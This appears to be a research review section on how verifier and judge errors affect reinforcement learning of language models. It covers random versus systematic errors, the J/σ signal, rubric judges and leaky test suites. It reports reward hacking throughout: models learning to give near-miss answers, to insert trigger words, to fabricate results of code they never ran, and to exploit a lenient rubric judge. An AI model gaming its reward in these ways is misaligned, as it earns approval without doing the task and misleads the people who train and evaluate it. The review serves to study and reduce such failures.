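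If the verifier gives scores, a developer can keep raising the approval threshold and drawing more attempts. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy then approaches a limit set by the verifier's behaviour at its strictest thresholds. If the verifier approves correct attempts at ten times the rate of wrong ones at those thresholds, the limit in the example is 71%. If some correct attempts score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. Submitting the highest-scoring of many attempts leads to the same limit, but usually takes more attempts to reach a given accuracy.

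Accuracy with only a few attempts is a poor guide to this limit, because it depends on how the verifier scores ordinary outputs, while the limit depends on the few outputs it scores highest. On one school maths problem, several verifiers gave almost the same accuracy when the system chose the best of up to three attempts, but their results diverged as the number of attempts grew. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one with few attempts but fell behind with more. The models in these experiments are small and old, but the proof applies to any verifier.

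### Training with random errors

Training a model on verdicts is mathematically close to using them to select its outputs. Suppose a verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, and training rewards approval but penalises any departure from the original model's behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal result is a model that answers as the original would if a filter removed everything the verifier rejects. In the example, that model would be right 43% of the time.

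If the verifier's errors are random on each attempt, a correct answer in the example gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.3, so a model that maximises its reward gives only correct answers. If the verifier instead makes the same errors every time, some wrong answers always get the full reward, and training does not steer the model away from them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast a model learns from random errors. They studied a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens those with above-average rewards. Each reward first goes through a standard conversion: subtract the group's average, then divide by its standard deviation, σ. After this step, the average difference between correct and wrong attempts is

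J / σ

Training moves the model towards correct answers when J is positive, but more slowly when J is small. When J is zero, training moves the model neither towards nor away from correct answers, and when J is negative, it makes the model worse. In one test, a small model that solved 12.8% of programming problems reached 20.8% after training with perfect verdicts, 18.6% with a J of 0.7 and 13.4% with a J of 0. With a J of −0.1, it ended at 0.16%.

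The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually catches up, but these runs were too short to test this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but can lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. A penalty for departing from the original model can make this drop in performance permanent.

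Some models learn well even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In a study by Lv and colleagues, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With all rewards correct, it reached 75.9%. Reversing 40% of verdicts gives a J of 0.2, about the same as the typical judge of student feedback. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which J alone would not predict.

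The harm also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, comparing groups of attempts at the same problem. When they reversed all the test results for a random 20% of groups, the final score was within one point of normal training, although the interval includes a loss of nearly three points. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing a whole group pushes the model the wrong way on one problem, and the other problems outweigh it. Errors within groups make the comparison between attempts less reliable on every problem.

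### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Judges rarely err at random. The judges in Jain and colleagues' study tended to miss the same errors, so some feature of those outputs probably led the judges to approve them. If a model can reliably produce that feature, training may reinforce it instead of real quality.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately created errors of this kind. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and introduced one fault at a time into the program. The table shows the models' true accuracy on new sums.

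| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
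| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the checker that accepted near misses, both models improved and then stalled. Within about 50 steps, they had learned to give answers close enough to the correct one to pass, and the checker approved nearly every wrong answer. Since all attempts then earned the same reward, training could no longer favor some over others.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the models used them with different kinds of working. They put "Certainly" in front of ordinary working, which often led to the right answer. To use "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and then made up its result. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the "conditional advantage", which is how much better or worse than average the attempts with a given feature are under perfect checking. Rewarding a common feature tended to cause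 collapse if its conditional advantage was negative, and usually led to a stall if it was positive. The models mostly dropped features that were rare and went with wrong answers.

A verifier's error rate before training predicts the results of training poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially approved fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced a worse final result. A fault may also have no effect if the model never triggers it. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", which would have triggered the fault, and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

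These faults are artificial, but real judges can cause similar trouble. Plesner and colleagues replaced their software tests with a model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B scored 0.871 when trained on the verdicts of a 30-billion-parameter judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one's approvals were less reliable. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B only once with each judge, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

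Some verifiers have even approved answers without any content, and models trained on the verdicts of such verifiers have collapsed.

### Why false approvals usually cost more

Rad and colleagues compared two verifiers with the same J of 0.3. One approved no wrong programs but rejected 70% of correct ones, and the model reached 16.0% with it. The other approved every correct program but also 70% of wrong ones, and the model reached 14.6% with it.

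The formula J / σ explains the difference. At first the model was right about 13% of the time, so a 70% false approval rate made 61% of all verdicts wrong, while a 70% false rejection rate made only 9% wrong. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, σ is about 0.44 with the lenient verifier and 0.19 with the strict one, so the strict verifier's signal is more than twice as strong.

When errors are purely random, false rejections do more harm than false approvals once the model gets most answers right, because most of its attempts can then be falsely rejected. This may be why OLMo3-7B, which approached 90% accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, ended up less accurate with random false rejections (80.0%) than with random false approvals (87.4%). Random false approvals are therefore worse mainly on problems that the model usually fails.

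The difference between false approvals and false rejections is more consistent for errors that a model can learn. To avoid a false rejection, the model still has to give a correct answer, only in another form. Egashira and colleagues tested this with a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, so the fault only delayed its progress. If the model can learn to trigger a false approval, it can earn the reward without being correct.

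False rejections still hurt training. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhangchen Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a rule-based checker that rejected many correct answers scored 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a small model overturned some of those rejections. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't learn that subject from it.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

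*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a case where persistent false approvals hardly mattered. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, has only about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained one copy of a small Qwen model with the original tests as the reward and another with the extended version's, repeating each run five times.

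The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained with them was only 0.2 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse. Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

This was true even though false approvals were common. On the 77 training tasks with known leaks, 46% of approved programs failed the extra tests. An audit of all 2,821 approved programs that failed found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or time limits.

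The share of false approvals didn't grow during training, and the model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. It seems to have kept making its usual mistakes rather than learning to seek false approvals. A test with gaps passes particular wrong programs on a particular task, so the model has no general trick to learn, whereas it could learn one from a checker that accepts near misses on every sum. When a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, they all earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the wrong ones.

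The runs lasted only 400 steps, and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might find patterns that these missed. Before training, though, a developer can see where the risk is by sampling programs from the untrained model and running them through both sets of tests. The leaks Zhang found this way predicted which tasks would later produce false approvals, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

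### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

For open-ended answers, the reward is often the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that a judge marks as met. This can fail because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because an answer meets the criteria but is still bad.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference from the training judge's scores came from the verdicts.

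With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15% and 21%. The share can rise because real improvements run out, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the model was learning to mislead the judge. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

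The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge approved an answer that gave only some of the things a criterion asked for. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the general topic. A developer could reduce the largest group by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

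A better judge didn't solve the problem with the rubrics. Gupta and Joshi found that strong judges preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including certain content, and few penalised added errors. The judges working without a rubric are also AI models and could have their own biases, such as a dislike of long answers. HealthBench can't resolve which model is better, because it also grades with rubrics.

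Models can exploit some of a judge's biases much sooner than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a judge. Gupta and Joshi report that models began to exploit six of eight of these biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short training run without problems is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe for a longer one.

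### What accuracy before training predicts

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set roughly predicts how well it will work as a reward. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

Finer differences in verifier accuracy are much less useful for predicting how well the trained model will perform. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier called xVerify that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers, but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more. They also cite a checklist judge that did worse than specialised reward models on RewardBench yet trained better models. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a fine-tuned model verifier was more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers, but the model trained with it learned to exploit it, and the verifier's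 rewards began to diverge from true accuracy at around step 450.

A fixed test set shows how a verifier judges a model's outputs before training. Training then changes those outputs, favouring the ones the verifier approves. Even when a model does not exploit the verifier, verifiers tend to catch a smaller share of the model's errors as it improves.

Improvement after training doesn't prove that a verifier is good either. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had seen many of the questions before. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. This is a concern for the whole field, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used one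 from the Qwen family. None of them trained agents on verdicts about long tasks.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false approvals and false rejections on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking true performance alongside the reward. Occasional exact checks can also help training. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one step in ten, models that would have stalled kept improving. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step.
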